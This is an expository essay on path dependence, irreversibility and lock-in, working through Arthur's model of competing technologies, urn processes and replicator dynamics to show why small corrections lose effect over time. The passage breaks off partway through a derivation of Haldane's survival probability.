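# Path dependence and irreversibility: why small corrections stop working and how to keep later change possible

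## The claim and the terms it uses

A process is path dependent if its later course or final state depends on which earlier events happened to occur. Economists developed the idea in the 1980s to explain how a technology can dominate a market without being the best available, and scholars have since applied it to government policy, the location of cities, law and pest control. Path dependence is closely tied to irreversibility. A change is irreversible if nobody can undo it, or if undoing it takes far more money or effort than making it did. Together, the two ideas support keeping the ability to change course, because small corrections that work early may do nothing later.

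The economist W. Brian Arthur (1983) gives a simple example in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*. Cars arrive on an imaginary island at about the same time, and drivers may use either side of the road, with no bias toward left or right. Each side becomes more attractive as a larger proportion of drivers use it, a property that economists call increasing returns. The proportions fluctuate at first, but once one side happens to get far enough ahead, the remaining drivers join it until everyone drives on the same side. A dog running into the road or the position of a traffic light may have determined which side.

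While some drivers still keep left and others keep right, a few of them can determine which side becomes standard. Once everyone drives on the same side, paying one driver to switch achieves nothing, since she would meet every other car head-on and nobody would follow her. Arthur concludes that policy must then find other means. A government can still order everyone to switch on the same day, but it has to alter signs and junctions across the country. IIASA, the Austrian research institute that published Arthur's paper, notes that few countries have moved from left to right because of the costs, and that Austria and Italy kept both standards for a transitional period in the 1920s and 1930s.

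The island contains most of a general argument:

1. Some processes narrow their own alternatives as they go on.
2. As the alternatives narrow, a correction of a given small size achieves less.
3. Correction is cheaper early than late.
4. Early on, nobody knows which correction the process will need.
5. Therefore, people who can influence such a process should protect the ability to change course before they choose the course.

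A "small correction" here means a small change in incentives, shares or rules that leaves the system's structure as it is. Arthur gives an exact test for whether such corrections work. He calls an outcome flexible if an arbitrarily small change in the payoff to one option, starting at any stage and kept up from then on, can still alter how many people choose each option at some later stage. The island fails this test because, after a certain stage, a small inducement has no effect on anyone.

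The claim is only that some processes behave like this. Hydroelectric dams do the opposite. As builders use up the good sites, each further dam costs more, and the alternatives to hydropower look better again. Arthur left open how much of the real economy his theory describes.

The claim that people know little early on matters more than it may seem to. Arthur advises a government with a clear favourite to tilt the process toward it at the outset, and such a government has little reason to pay for alternatives. But the eventual returns to a technology may be hard to determine, and he points to the controversy over subsidies for solar energy. Correction is therefore easiest when people know least about which correction they want.

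Even if we grant all four premises, the conclusion does not strictly follow, because keeping alternatives available takes money and attention. Arthur weighs the losses from being stuck with an inferior technology against the equally obvious expense of exploring large numbers of unknown paths. The argument therefore also needs the premise that the capacity for reconfiguration is worth what it takes to maintain in the case at hand. This capacity is the ability to move later to a substantially different arrangement at a cost that those concerned can bear.

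### Two kinds of path dependence

The political scientist Scott Page thought that "path dependence" had become a fashionable way of saying that history matters. To make the term useful again, Page (2006), in *Path Dependence*, describes a process as a rule that takes the history so far and yields the next outcome, or a set of probabilities for the next outcome. He then separates two properties:

- In an *outcome-dependent* process, what happens in a given period varies with what happened earlier, or with which period it is.
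- In an *equilibrium-dependent* process, earlier events also affect the long-run distribution, meaning how often each possible outcome occurs over a very long time.

Equilibrium dependence implies outcome dependence, but the reverse does not hold. Page gives two examples of outcome dependence without equilibrium dependence. In early Stuart England, according to an account Page takes from John Ferejohn, eligible men took turns holding a seat. Who held it in a given period depended on who had held it before, but over time each man held it about equally often. The other example is the westward expansion of the United States. Suppose that expansion was bound to happen, as the politicians who spoke of "manifest destiny" believed. Then the regions that gained population in 1852 depended on where people had moved in the previous three years, but people from Ohio would eventually have reached California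 with or without a gold strike there.

Outcome dependence alone gives no reason to fear for the long run. If the process will return to the same distribution anyway, someone who dislikes its present state can wait, though the wait may be too long to help the people living through it. There is a special reason to correct early only when the long-run distribution itself depends on earlier events. Historical evidence often doesn't show this. A researcher who finds that one decade's policy depended on the previous decade's has shown only outcome dependence. In *Measures of Tipping Points, Robustness, and Path Dependence*, Bramson (2008) argues that if a system has only one possible long-run outcome, that outcome at least should be called path-independent.

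Page also objects to treating path dependence and increasing returns as the same thing. He argues that increasing returns are neither necessary nor sufficient for path dependence, because almost any effect of one choice on the value of other choices can produce it, including the effect of a limited budget or limited space. He illustrates this with Jacob Hacker's history of American health insurance. Roosevelt obtained public pensions but no national health care. Wage controls during the Second World War then stopped firms from raising pay but left them free to offer benefits, so firms competed for workers by offering health insurance. Unions and employees came to expect it, and a health-care system developed that catered to firms and put individual plans at a disadvantage. Page thinks it too simple to say that employer insurance became more attractive as more employers offered it, since the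 wage controls and the disadvantage to individual plans contributed much to the outcome.

In some processes, the outcome depends on which events occurred but not on their order. Page called this "phat dependence" ("phat" is an anagram of "path"). Early events can also make an outcome more or less likely without determining it. For example, courts that follow precedent give weight to early decisions but sometimes overturn them.

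### Irreversibility as a matter of cost

Sunstein (2010) points out in *Irreversibility* that any loss is in a sense irreversible, because time runs in one direction. He offers two narrower meanings. In the first, the word refers to what economists call option value, the value of staying flexible when the future is uncertain, so that one can choose later with better information. In the second, it refers to the loss of something distinctive or even unique in kind, which nothing gained elsewhere makes up for. Philosophers call such goods incommensurable, meaning that no common scale measures them against other goods.

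The two meanings give different reasons for caution. A dam that would flood a valley shows the difference. If people may learn in ten years that they do not need the electricity, waiting has option value, which depends on how likely they are to learn something that would change their decision. If the valley is the last home of a species, flooding it would be a grave loss even if there were nothing left to learn. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, counts a loss as irreparable when nothing can restore the earlier state, when what can be done is not enough, or when outsiders can never know whether it is enough. He describes a precautionary principle under which people pay a premium to keep things as they are and stay flexible while new information comes in.

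For the argument about small corrections, the useful measure of irreversibility is how much harder a change is to undo than to make, so irreversibility is a matter of degree. The island's first ten drivers settled on a side of the road without effort, but switching sides later takes a national programme. The loss of something unique is at the far end of the scale because no amount of money or effort can restore it.

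Irreversibility and path dependence can occur separately. A group of friends may meet at a certain café only because it was raining on the day they first met and the café was close. Their habit is path dependent, but one message would change it. The settlement of the American West, if it was bound to happen, is the opposite case, because no early event altered the final result and nobody could easily have undone it.

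### Lock-in and the shrinking scope for choice

Writers use "lock-in" for several things. In Arthur's model, a market is locked in when every later adopter chooses the same technology. Page lists lock-in as one of the *causes* of path dependence, in which one choice has become better than any other because enough people have already made it. *AGI and Lock-in*, an essay by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman on how artificial general intelligence could affect the stability of institutions, gives the broadest definition. A feature of the world is locked in at a certain time if there is notable uncertainty before then about how it will turn out in the long run, and significantly less uncertainty afterwards, with only a much smaller set of possibilities still having more than a trivial probability.

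Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, adopts this definition in its essay *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) after criticising two alternatives. The first, a state that nobody can escape, excludes societies whose rulers could change things but never will. The second, a state that persists with high probability, depends on what counts as the same state. A society in an endless cycle of boom and bust, for example, never stays in one condition, yet its range of futures is narrow. The definition by uncertainty handles both cases, but it is vague. Forethought concedes that there is no clear threshold at which uncertainty becomes "notable" or its reduction "significant", so lock-in shades into ordinary path dependence.

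The definition by uncertainty compares the states before and after, while research on organisations describes the process between them. *Organizational Path Dependence* (Sydow, Schreyögg and Koch, 2009) divides this process into three phases over which the scope for choice shrinks.

In the *preformation* phase, the range of options is wide but never unlimited, because an organisation's routines and culture already favour some of them. Then a decision, small or large, sets off a self-reinforcing process. For example, Matsushita's agreement with the major Hollywood studios was a deliberate move that became the crucial step in the victory of its VHS video format over Sony's Beta.

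In the *formation* phase, repeating a choice brings benefits. A rule saves more effort when more colleagues follow it, and compatible practices work better together than separately. People get better at a practice as they use it, and they adopt what they expect others to adopt. They can still choose differently, but each repetition makes the initial decision harder to reverse.

In the *lock-in* phase, the pattern has become fixed, and even newcomers have to adopt it. Markets can reach an extreme form of lock-in, close to what mathematicians call an absorbing state, which a process never leaves by its own dynamics. Organisations seldom get that far, and the authors prefer to describe their lock-in as a corridor within which people can still vary what they do.

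This sequence clears up a confusion in the older theory. Arthur had listed unpredictability and inflexibility as properties of path-dependent processes in general. Sydow and colleagues observe that the two occur at different stages. The process is unpredictable at the beginning, when it is still flexible, and inflexible at the end, when its outcome is easy to predict. So it is easiest to correct when people know least about where it will lead.

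Sydow, Schreyögg and Koch returned to the theory a decade later in *On the Theory of Organizational Path Dependence* (2020), where they argue that self-reinforcement has ceased by the time of lock-in and that other things then hold the pattern in place. They cite a case study by Blagoev and Schreyögg of an organisation with extra-long working hours, where recruiting, project pricing and meeting schedules had all adapted to the long hours. In such a case, removing whatever first made long hours worthwhile may not shorten them. That would be hysteresis, where a change persists after its cause is removed. Sydow, Schreyögg and Koch also insist that this whole development is the exception among organisational processes, so an old habit is not necessarily a case of lock-in.

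The 2009 article says that getting out of path dependence requires, at a minimum, that somebody restore a real choice by adding at least one alternative course of action. It says the alternative must be superior to the existing course, because an inferior one would give nobody a real choice. This seems too strict. An alternative that is merely as good would also give people a choice, and whether it is better depends on whose standpoint one takes, as the article says of efficiency in general. The 2020 article by the same authors uses the looser phrase "at least one viable alternative", which is closer to what the argument about changing course needs.

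### Measuring concentration

"Narrowing" can be given a number. Suppose that there are several options and that option $i$ has the share $p_i$. The entropy of the distribution is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

and the effective number of options is $e^H$. It is the number of equally large options that would be exactly as spread out as the actual ones. An option with no share at all adds nothing to the sum.

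| Shares of four options | Entropy | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 1.386 | 4.00 |
| 70%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 0.940 | 2.56 |
| 97%, 1%, 1%, 1% | 0.168 | 1.18 |
| 97%, 3%, 0%, 0% | 0.135 | 1.14 |

The first three rows each have four options by a plain count, but the third has hardly more than one in practice. The effective number reflects that difference. However, it barely changes between the last two rows, even though half of the options disappear, because it weights each option by its present share and not by how useful it might be as a fallback.

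The result also depends on how one draws the categories. Arthur mentions that dozens of different steam cars existed in 1904. The car market of that time had great variety if one counts makes, but little if one counts power sources, which were steam, electricity and petrol. The count of power sources is usually the relevant one for questions about changing course, because having ten makes of steam car offers little protection if the fault lies in steam power itself.

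Finally, concentration does not measure how hard it is to switch. If 97% of a town's residents buy the same brand of salt, the effective number of brands is close to one, yet any resident could switch tomorrow.

### Shares and forecasts

When people say that "probability mass" has gathered on one option, they may mean actual shares in a population, such as the 97% of drivers who keep to the right, or an observer's forecast, such as a 97% probability that driving on the right will become the standard. The entropy formula gives the same result for both sets of numbers, even though one is current behavior and the other is a prediction.

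A forecast can be more or less certain than the current shares suggest. When 60% of the island's drivers are on the right and every new arrival joins them, the shares are still fairly even, but an observer who understands the process may be almost sure how it will end. In the 1890s nearly everyone still travelled by horse, but steam, electricity and petrol were competing to replace it, so the forecast was very uncertain.

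A forecast can also narrow because the forecaster has learned something, even if nothing on the road has changed. Arthur treats the island's "small events" as those outside an observer's knowledge, and he allows that someone with infinitely detailed knowledge could presumably have predicted the winning side. Under Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's definition, the island would never become locked in for that person, because she had no uncertainty to lose, even though the last driver to arrive would be just as unable to change sides. Claims of lock-in therefore need to specify an observer whose information stays the same before and after.

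A forecast can also be near-certain even when change would be easy. This case led Forethought to reject definitions based on the impossibility of escape. The people in power could alter their society, but they won't because they don't want to. Imagine a ruler who can amend the constitution with a signature and is content with it. An observer may put the chance of amendment at 1%. If we measure reversibility by how hard change is, the constitution is perfectly reversible for the ruler. His subjects may want change badly, but they could need a revolution to get it. Making amendments even easier would help nobody, since difficulty was never the ruler's reason for leaving the text alone.

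To tell such cases apart, an observer needs a second forecast of what would happen if somebody tried to change things. On the island, once everyone drives on the right, the forecast is 99% for the right, and it stays at 99% if somebody pays one driver to switch to the left. In the ruler's country, the forecast is 99% for the old constitution, but it falls to almost nothing if the ruler changes his mind. The gap between the two forecasts shows how much a given correction can still achieve.

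## How increasing returns make small subsidies useless

Arthur's model of competing technologies lets us calculate how much a correction can still achieve at each moment. In 1890 the economist Alfred Marshall had speculated that if several firms all enjoyed increasing returns, the market would go to whichever got a good start, but he could not say which one that would be. Arthur treated the build-up of a market as a random process, so he could calculate the odds of each outcome. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) describes a locked-in path as "not easy to change by standard tax or subsidy policies". The working paper version goes further and says that a marginal subsidy has no effect at all after lock-in.

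### The model

Two technologies, A and B, compete to replace an obsolete one. People arrive one at a time, as their old equipment wears out, and each chooses A or B on arrival and keeps it for good. Half, the R-types, naturally prefer A, and the other half, the S-types, prefer B. An observer knows everything about these people except the order in which they will arrive, so to the observer the next arrival is equally likely to be an R or an S. The order of arrival is the source of chance here, as the dog and the traffic light were on the island.

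An adopter's return has a part that reflects natural preference and a part that depends on how many people have already adopted the technology, $n_A$ or $n_B$:

| | Return from A | Return from B |
|---|---|---|
| R-type | $a_R + r\,n_A$ | $b_R + r\,n_B$ |
| S-type | $a_S + s\,n_A$ | $b_S + s\,n_B$ |

Here $a_R > b_R$ and $b_S > a_S$. If $r$ and $s$ are positive, returns increase with adoption, for instance because engineers learn from a technology in use and improve it. If $r$ and $s$ are negative, returns diminish, as with hydroelectric dams. If both are zero, returns are constant.

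Let $d = n_A - n_B$ be A's lead. With increasing returns, an S-type gives up her preference for B once

$$d > \frac{b_S - a_S}{s}$$

and an R-type gives up his preference for A once B's lead exceeds $(a_R - b_R)/r$. Between these two points everyone follows their own taste, and the lead goes up or down by one with equal probability, like the winnings of a gambler who bets on coin tosses. Beyond either point both types choose the leader, and its lead can only grow. Mathematicians call this a random walk with absorbing barriers. If arrivals never stop, the walk reaches one of the barriers with probability one.

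Arthur deliberately left out several complications. In his model, people cannot wait for returns to rise, their returns do not depend on what later adopters will do, and no firm owns either technology or sets its price.

### One extra adopter

Let the natural preference be worth 10 to each type, and let each earlier adoption add 1. The barriers then lie at $d = 10$ and $d = -10$, if people who are indifferent choose the leader. Write $P(d)$ for the chance that A takes the market. The next arrival raises or lowers the lead by one with equal probability, so $P(d)$ is the average of $P(d-1)$ and $P(d+1)$. It must therefore rise in a straight line from 0 at one barrier to 1 at the other:

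$$P(d) = \frac{d + 10}{20}$$

One extra adopter changes A's chance of winning by 5 percentage points, whether A and B are level or A is nine ahead. A permanent subsidy of 1 to B has an effect of the same size. S-types now keep choosing B until A leads by 11, R-types switch to B when B leads by 9, and A's chance of winning when the two are level falls from 50% to 45%.

The correction therefore keeps its full strength until A reaches the barrier, then stops working altogether. When A is 11 ahead, an extra adopter of B brings the lead back to 10, where the next arrival still chooses A whatever her type. A race that starts level takes an average of 100 adoptions to reach a barrier (the product of the distances to the two barriers), but any single race may be much shorter or longer.

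A measure of concentration would not detect lock-in when it happens. If the race lasts 1,000 adoptions, A has 505 adopters and B has 495 at the moment of lock-in. The effective number of options is still 1.9999, although every later arrival will choose A.

After lock-in, the subsidy B needs grows by 1 with each new adopter. A hundred adopters later, A leads by 110, and an S-type gets 100 more from A than from B, even allowing for her taste for B. A subsidy below 100 therefore changes nobody's choice, and an R-type would need 120. To bring the lead back to about 10, a government would have to win over about 100 arrivals in a row, of both types, at a total cost of about 7,000, and A would still be the likely winner. At the start, a subsidy of a little over 10 would have persuaded a single R-type to take B, which would have cut A's chance of winning from 55% to 45%.

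Even a larger fixed subsidy won't keep both technologies in use. Suppose that A leads by 110 and the government offers a permanent subsidy to B. A subsidy below 100 changes nothing, while one above 120 makes everyone choose B from then on. A subsidy between the two restarts the random walk, but with new barriers. If the subsidy is 110, for example, the barriers are at leads of 100 and 120 for A, and the walk will end at one of them. Arthur similarly writes that a government that tries to balance road and rail by subsidising whichever has fallen behind "pushes policy onto a razor-edge".

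Arthur thinks that real cases most often arise when people adopt a technology because it suits them and conditions then change. He mentions the programming language FORTRAN and the narrow gauge of British railways. In the model, this is a run of R-types followed only by S-types. Ten R-types at the beginning are enough to make every later S-type choose A, although each would have chosen B in an empty market.

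The winner need not be the better technology either. Suppose all adopters are alike, A is worth 10 plus 1 for each earlier adopter, and B is worth 2 for each earlier adopter. The first person takes A, and so does everyone after her. Had they all taken B, everyone from the twelfth person onward would have done better. Page, in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In*, writes that economists had tended to assume markets choose the best technology, and credits Arthur's article with showing that this holds only under certain conditions.

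### What "flexible" means

Only diminishing returns pass Arthur's test for flexibility, under which even the smallest lasting subsidy must still be able to alter later choices.

| Returns | Behaviour of the lead | Long-run shares | Flexible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diminishing | Stays between two reflecting barriers | Half each | Yes |
| Constant | Wanders without barriers | Half each | No |
| Increasing | Ends at an absorbing barrier | All A or all B | No |

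Returns in the example become diminishing if each adoption subtracts 1 instead of adding it. When A is 10 ahead, even R-types choose B, so A's lead shrinks again. A subsidy of 1 to B shifts the whole band down by one, so the lead stays between −11 and 9. This works at any stage, because the lead keeps returning to the edges of the band. But the subsidy gains B only about one adopter, and the shares still approach one half. Flexibility in Arthur's sense means that small corrections never stop working, though they may never have much effect. Under increasing returns, the same subsidy lowers A's expected final share by 5 points if it comes in time, but has no effect if it comes too late.

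Constant returns fail the test for a different reason. R-types always choose A and S-types always choose B, so a subsidy of less than 10 never changes anyone's choice. An ineffective subsidy therefore doesn't prove lock-in, since people may simply have strong preferences. The subsidy needed to change their choices stays at 10 under constant returns but keeps growing after lock-in.

### How much depends on the assumptions

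The sudden failure comes partly from having only two types of people. If everyone's preferences differ, Arthur expects people to switch gradually as the lead grows, instead of at hard barriers. For example, suppose preferences range evenly from 10 in favour of A to 10 in favour of B. When A is five ahead, three quarters of arrivals choose it. The walk now drifts toward the leader and corrections weaken as the lead grows, but everyone still chooses A once its lead reaches 10. If a few enthusiasts would choose B however far behind it was, no lead could eliminate B entirely.

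Lock-in can also fail to occur. If the benefits of learning run out, returns to both technologies level off, much as they would under constant returns, and A and B can share the market. In a finite population, the walk may not reach a barrier before arrivals stop. Expectations make lock-in more likely, because when people choose a standard based on what they think others will choose later, a belief with little basis can fulfil itself. The 1989 article says that even rational expectations can make lock-in worse.

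### The Pólya urn

In Arthur's model, a correction fails because one technology has pulled ahead. Corrections can also lose their effect while the alternatives are exactly level, as in the Pólya urn. The urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Somebody draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this indefinitely. The share of red balls eventually settles, but it can settle at any value. Page gives 80% and 63% as examples.

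At any moment, the expected final share of red equals the present share. If $k$ of $N$ balls are red, the expected share after the next draw is

$$\frac{k}{N}\cdot\frac{k+1}{N+1} + \left(1-\frac{k}{N}\right)\frac{k}{N+1} = \frac{k}{N}$$

and the same holds for every later draw. Now add one extra red ball by hand. In an urn with one ball of each colour, the expected final share of red rises from 1/2 to 2/3. In an urn with 50 of each, it rises only to 51/101, or about 50.5%. Getting it to 2/3 would take 50 extra red balls.

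Red and blue have equal shares in both urns, but the larger urn's final share is more predictable and harder to change, only because more balls have accumulated in it. The new urn is equally likely to end at any share of red, while the urn with 50 of each will end between 40% and 60% red about 95 times in 100.

This rigidity grows gradually, is never complete, and depends on what counts as a small correction. A single ball matters less as the urn fills, but adding red balls equal to 1% of the contents has the same effect in a full urn as in an almost empty one. In Arthur's model, by contrast, once the lead is far past the barrier, even a 1% shift in the shares may have no effect.

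Dosi and Kaniovski (1994), in *On "Badly Behaved" Dynamics*, use a more general urn that separates the two kinds of rigidity. Let $x$ be the share of white balls and $f(x)$ the chance that the next ball is white. When the urn holds $N$ balls, the expected movement of the share is roughly

$$\frac{f(x) - x}{N}$$

The denominator represents the weight of history, and the numerator represents the pull toward a particular share. In the Pólya urn, $f(x) = x$, so the pull is zero and the share can settle anywhere.

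Other rules do pull the market toward particular shares. Dosi and Kaniovski consider newcomers who ask an odd number of existing users which technology they have and copy the majority. If they ask three users, the next person chooses A with probability $f(x) = 3x^2 - 2x^3$, where $x$ is A's current share. When 60% of people use A, that probability is 64.8%, so the majority tends to grow. The market ends with all A or all B, and has zero probability of settling at an even split. If newcomers instead copy the minority of their sample, the market settles at half each.

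The copying rule does not require the technology to get better with use. People who follow others because they cannot judge quality for themselves can create the same dynamics. Copying also never shuts out B completely. When 97% of people use A, about one newcomer in 380 still meets a sample in which the majority use B. A correction in such a market becomes less effective as the number of users grows and as newcomers are drawn to the leader, but its effect never falls to exactly zero.

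### Are increasing returns the cause?

Page claims that increasing returns are neither necessary nor sufficient for path dependence, and he supports this with his own urn models. He says an urn has increasing returns if drawing a colour makes that colour more likely on the next draw.

Page uses an urn with one maroon ball and two brown ones to show that increasing returns are not sufficient for path dependence. Whoever draws maroon puts it back with one more maroon ball and one more brown. Whoever draws brown in period $t$ puts it back with $2^t$ more brown balls. Either colour becomes more likely after somebody draws it, but brown's advantage is so large that the urn always ends up almost entirely brown, whatever the early draws. Page suspects that the car market worked this way. Petrol, steam and electric cars all got cheaper with scale, but petrol was easier to take to the farms where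 most Americans lived, and he thinks it would win almost every time if history ran again. Arthur had attributed petrol's victory over steam to a small temporary lead gained between 1896 and 1898. Page's explicit comparison is that nobody can carry electricity in a can, which counts against the electric car but doesn't settle whether steam could have won.

For the other half of the claim, Page uses four colours. Drawing red adds a maroon ball and drawing maroon adds a red one, and green and brown likewise add each other. Drawing a colour makes it slightly less likely to be drawn next, so no colour has increasing returns. But if we paint the red balls maroon and the green balls brown, we have the Pólya urn again, and its final shares depend on the early draws. One could reply that the *pairs* have increasing returns, and that Page has only divided the categories too finely.

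A footnote in his article contains a better example. An urn holds ten maroon and ten brown balls. In each of 19 periods, somebody draws a ball and throws it away, after which only the last ball can be drawn. Each draw makes its own colour scarcer, no matter how we group the balls, yet there are two possible final states. The urn is also an exception to the rule that early corrections have the most effect. When options disappear through depletion, the best time to intervene may be the last possible moment. Removing one extra maroon ball at the beginning lowers the chance of a maroon finish from 50% to 47.4%, while removing the maroon ball when one of each colour remains guarantees a brown finish.

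Page thinks that the real cause of path dependence in many famous cases is whatever makes one choice exclude another. He illustrates this with the QWERTY typewriter, whose history is much disputed. A salesman repeatedly visits five people, offering a QWERTY machine on some visits and a machine with a different keyboard on others, always for \$5. Person $i$ values either machine at $2i$ dollars, plus \$2 for each owner of the same kind. At first only persons 3, 4 and 5 will buy. Each sale makes that kind of machine more attractive to the rest, and eventually everyone owns one. The same happens with the other kind, so everyone ends up owning both whatever the order of the visits, and the benefit from fellow users has not produced path dependence.

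Next, Page removes that benefit and lets each sale *lower* the value of the rival machine by \$2. If persons 5 and 4 both buy QWERTY, person 3 will buy only QWERTY and nobody ever buys the other kind, but if person 4 buys the other kind instead, both kinds sell. The order of events therefore matters even without increasing returns in the absolute sense.

Arthur's model holds up against this objection because it already includes exclusion. He says technologies compete when adopting one tends to displace or preclude adopting the other, and each adopter in his model chooses one and keeps it. Page notes that limiting people to one purchase is equivalent to one machine having a negative effect on the other, and that his first version would also become path dependent with such a limit. His objection does change what a policymaker should look for, because a subsidy to B works against A's accumulated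 advantage but leaves the exclusion in place. If people could cheaply use both technologies, A's popularity would not keep them from B.

### Ways out of a lock-in

Arthur's remedies apply mostly before lock-in. In his model, people neglect promising but undeveloped technologies because nobody rewards them for the improvements their adoption brings to later users. He suggests giving early adopters limited rights to compensation, but doubts that this would work well. Latecomers could easily get around narrow rights, while rights over something as broad as steam propulsion would stop other people from exploring it.

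Leydesdorff and Van den Besselaar (2010), in *Competing Technologies*, simulated the model to see what could undo a lock-in. In their main version, the natural preference is 0.6 and each adoption adds 0.01, so the barriers are at leads of 60. They waited until A had two thirds of a market of more than 2,000 adopters, then gave B a technological breakthrough. Both types' liking for B rose tenfold and their liking for A fell to a tenth, but none of the lock-ins was reversed.

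In a market of 6,000 adopters, a two-thirds share is a lead of 2,000, which is worth 20 to each new arrival, while an S-type's preference for B was worth only about 8 even after the breakthrough. When Leydesdorff and Van den Besselaar changed the parameters by another factor of ten, they did reverse the lock-in, and in a large enough market the shares sometimes returned to balance. So their statement that lock-in prevents a superior technology from leaping ahead is too strong. The improvement has to outweigh the accumulated lead, and because that lead grows over time, a later improvement has to be larger.

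Setting $s$ to zero, so that S-types no longer cared how many others used a technology, worked better. S-types went back to B, and the market tended toward an even split. That split could still break down, because R-types still value adoption and would follow B if chance took it far enough ahead. Raising $s$ a thousandfold left the lock-in intact, which makes sense because S-types who care more about adoption have more reason to stay with the leader.

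The results change if the benefit from earlier adopters depends on the technology instead of the person. Leydesdorff and Van den Besselaar halved the benefit that each earlier adopter of A brings to the next, and the lock-in switched to B. With two thirds of the market, A has twice as many adopters as B, so halving the benefit per adopter cancels the whole advantage of its larger share. How well a correction works depends heavily on which term in the model it changes, even when the market shares are the same.

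Dolfsma and Leydesdorff (2009), in *Lock-in & Break-out from Technological Trajectories*, blur this difference when they turn the condition $s = 0$ into advice. They call $s$ the network parameter of the losing technology and suggest that a firm may have to destroy its own network effects to get back into the market. But in the equation, $s$ is a parameter for the people who prefer B, and it multiplies the number of adopters of each technology. Destroying only B's network benefit would leave A's in place and make B even less attractive. Compatibility fits the condition better, because A's lead matters less to a buyer the more she can share with users of the other system. Dolfsma and Leydesdorff mention that a competition authority could make Microsoft publish its operating system's source code so that other firms' products can work with it.

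Ignorance of market shares can also prevent lock-in. Leydesdorff and Van den Besselaar assumed that people cannot perceive a lead of less than 5% of the market and follow their own taste when they see no lead. Lock-in then failed to develop in nine runs out of ten. A lead of 60 adopters is enough to change an S-type's choice, but once there are more than 1,200 adopters, it is less than 5% of the market and nobody notices it. As the market grows, a noticeable lead has to be larger, and chance produces leads of 5% less and less often. The results were similar when people gave up their preferred technology only for an expected gain of at least 5%.

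Dolfsma and Leydesdorff conclude that lock-in is most likely early, while the market is small. They advise a government that wants to keep rival technologies in competition to buy the one that appears to be losing at that stage. The government might even withhold information about market shares, though this would also hide facts that buyers have good reason to want, such as whether anyone will still make spare parts. Large buyers sometimes keep a rival supplier in business to protect themselves, as airlines do when they order from both Airbus and Boeing.

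Dolfsma and Leydesdorff's own model of escape adds a third influence, such as political decisions or a neighbouring market, to the technology and the market that have adapted to each other. They represent two coupled processes by amounts $x_1$ and $x_2$, which decay at rate $a$ and affect each other with strength $D$. Subtracting one of their equations from the other gives the growth of the difference between the two:

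$$\frac{d(x_1 - x_2)}{dt} = (2D - a)(x_1 - x_2)$$

If $D$ is greater than $a/2$, any small difference grows and the old arrangement breaks up. Although $D$ is called diffusion, it enlarges differences, whereas ordinary diffusion evens them out. The equations therefore have a built-in tendency to split. They show how a stronger connection could destabilise a settled pair, but not how strong the connection must be in an actual market or which side will gain.

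Their example of such an escape is the end of VHS, which dominated home video for years after it beat Betamax. DVDs spread partly because they could store more data, an advantage that had little to do with video. Once they had spread far enough for that reason, buyers began to replace their cassettes as well.

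## What happens when few alternatives remain

In Arthur's model, B gets harder to bring back because each new adopter makes A more attractive. But even if popularity brought no benefit, a correction would change market shares more slowly once one option had nearly all of the market.

### Why the same push moves a large share less

Take two types, A and B, that multiply at constant rates $g_A$ and $g_B$, like two strains of yeast in a vat. If A's share is $p$, the whole population grows at the average rate $p\,g_A + (1-p)\,g_B$. A's share grows at the difference between A's own rate and that average:

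$$\frac{1}{p}\frac{dp}{dt} = g_A - \big[p\,g_A + (1-p)\,g_B\big] = (1-p)(g_A - g_B)$$

With $s$ for A's advantage, $g_A - g_B$, this becomes the replicator equation for two types, which biologists use to describe natural selection:

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = s\,p(1-p)$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 when A has half the population and 0.0099 when A has 99%. The same advantage or disadvantage therefore changes A's share about 1/25 as much at 99% as at 50%.

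Mercure, Lam and colleagues (2017), in *Integrated assessment modelling as a positive science*, use the replicator equation to project which cars people will buy. In their model, buyers compare cars in pairs and do not know every model on the market. How often a given comparison takes place depends on market shares, because people learn about cars by seeing them and a small industry can build only a few. When 99% of cars burn petrol, few buyers compare a petrol car with an electric one. If everyone instead chose from a complete catalogue and any factory could meet any order, a subsidy could change sales at once, however uneven they had been. The factor $p(1-p)$ therefore applies to markets where options spread by contact or copying, not to every market.

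It also appears in language models, which compute a score for each possible next word and turn the scores into probabilities with a formula called softmax. If there are only two possible words and the first word's score is higher by $z$, its probability is $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, and $p$ changes with $z$ at the rate $p(1-p)$.

Evidence similarly changes a confident belief less than an uncertain one. Under Bayes' rule, a person multiplies her odds by the strength of the evidence. Suppose she learns something that is three times as likely if her belief is false as if it is true. If she was 50% sure, she is now 25% sure. If she was 99.9% sure, her odds fall from 999 to 1 to 333 to 1, and she is still 99.7% sure.

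| Leader's share, or confidence in a belief | $p(1-p)$ | After three-to-one evidence against it | Periods until a rival with a 5% advantage reaches half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 25% | 0 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 75% | 44 |
| 99% | 0.0099 | 97.1% | 92 |
| 99.9% | 0.0010 | 99.7% | 138 |

The last column is less discouraging than the others. Under the replicator equation, the logarithm of the odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, changes by $s$ per period whatever the shares are. An alternative that starts with a 0.1% share and an advantage of 5% per period takes about 138 periods to reach half, and one that starts with 1% takes about 92. Each tenfold cut in the starting share adds only about 46 periods.

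Someone who checks too early could easily think the correction has failed. After 20 periods, the alternative has grown from 0.1% to only 0.27%, whereas the same push would have taken an alternative at 50% to 73%. If the support ends then, the alternative keeps its gain, but that gain is only 0.17 percentage points.

In Arthur's model, by contrast, waiting makes things worse if the subsidy is too small. The two situations may look the same in market shares for a long time, so the person in charge of the correction has to find out whether those who face the choice now prefer the alternative.

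### Extinction

The replicator equation also implies that an alternative with a share of zero stays at zero, however large its advantage. The equation never reduces a positive share to zero, because it treats populations as infinitely divisible. Real populations consist of whole individuals, and chance can remove the last few.

Biologists call these chance changes genetic drift. In a simple model, a population has a fixed size, and each member of the new generation copies a randomly chosen member of the old one. Even if no type has an advantage, the shares change at random until one type has the whole population, which biologists call fixation. In that case, a type's probability of reaching fixation equals its present share, so a single copy among 1,000 has one chance in 1,000.

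An advantage helps a single copy less than one might expect. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane calculated in 1927 that a new type with a small advantage $s$ survives with a probability of only about $2s$. Suppose that each copy leaves $1+s$ copies on average, with the actual number varying at random (according to a Poisson distribution). If $\pi$ is the probability that the line of descent from one copy survives, then the line dies out with probability

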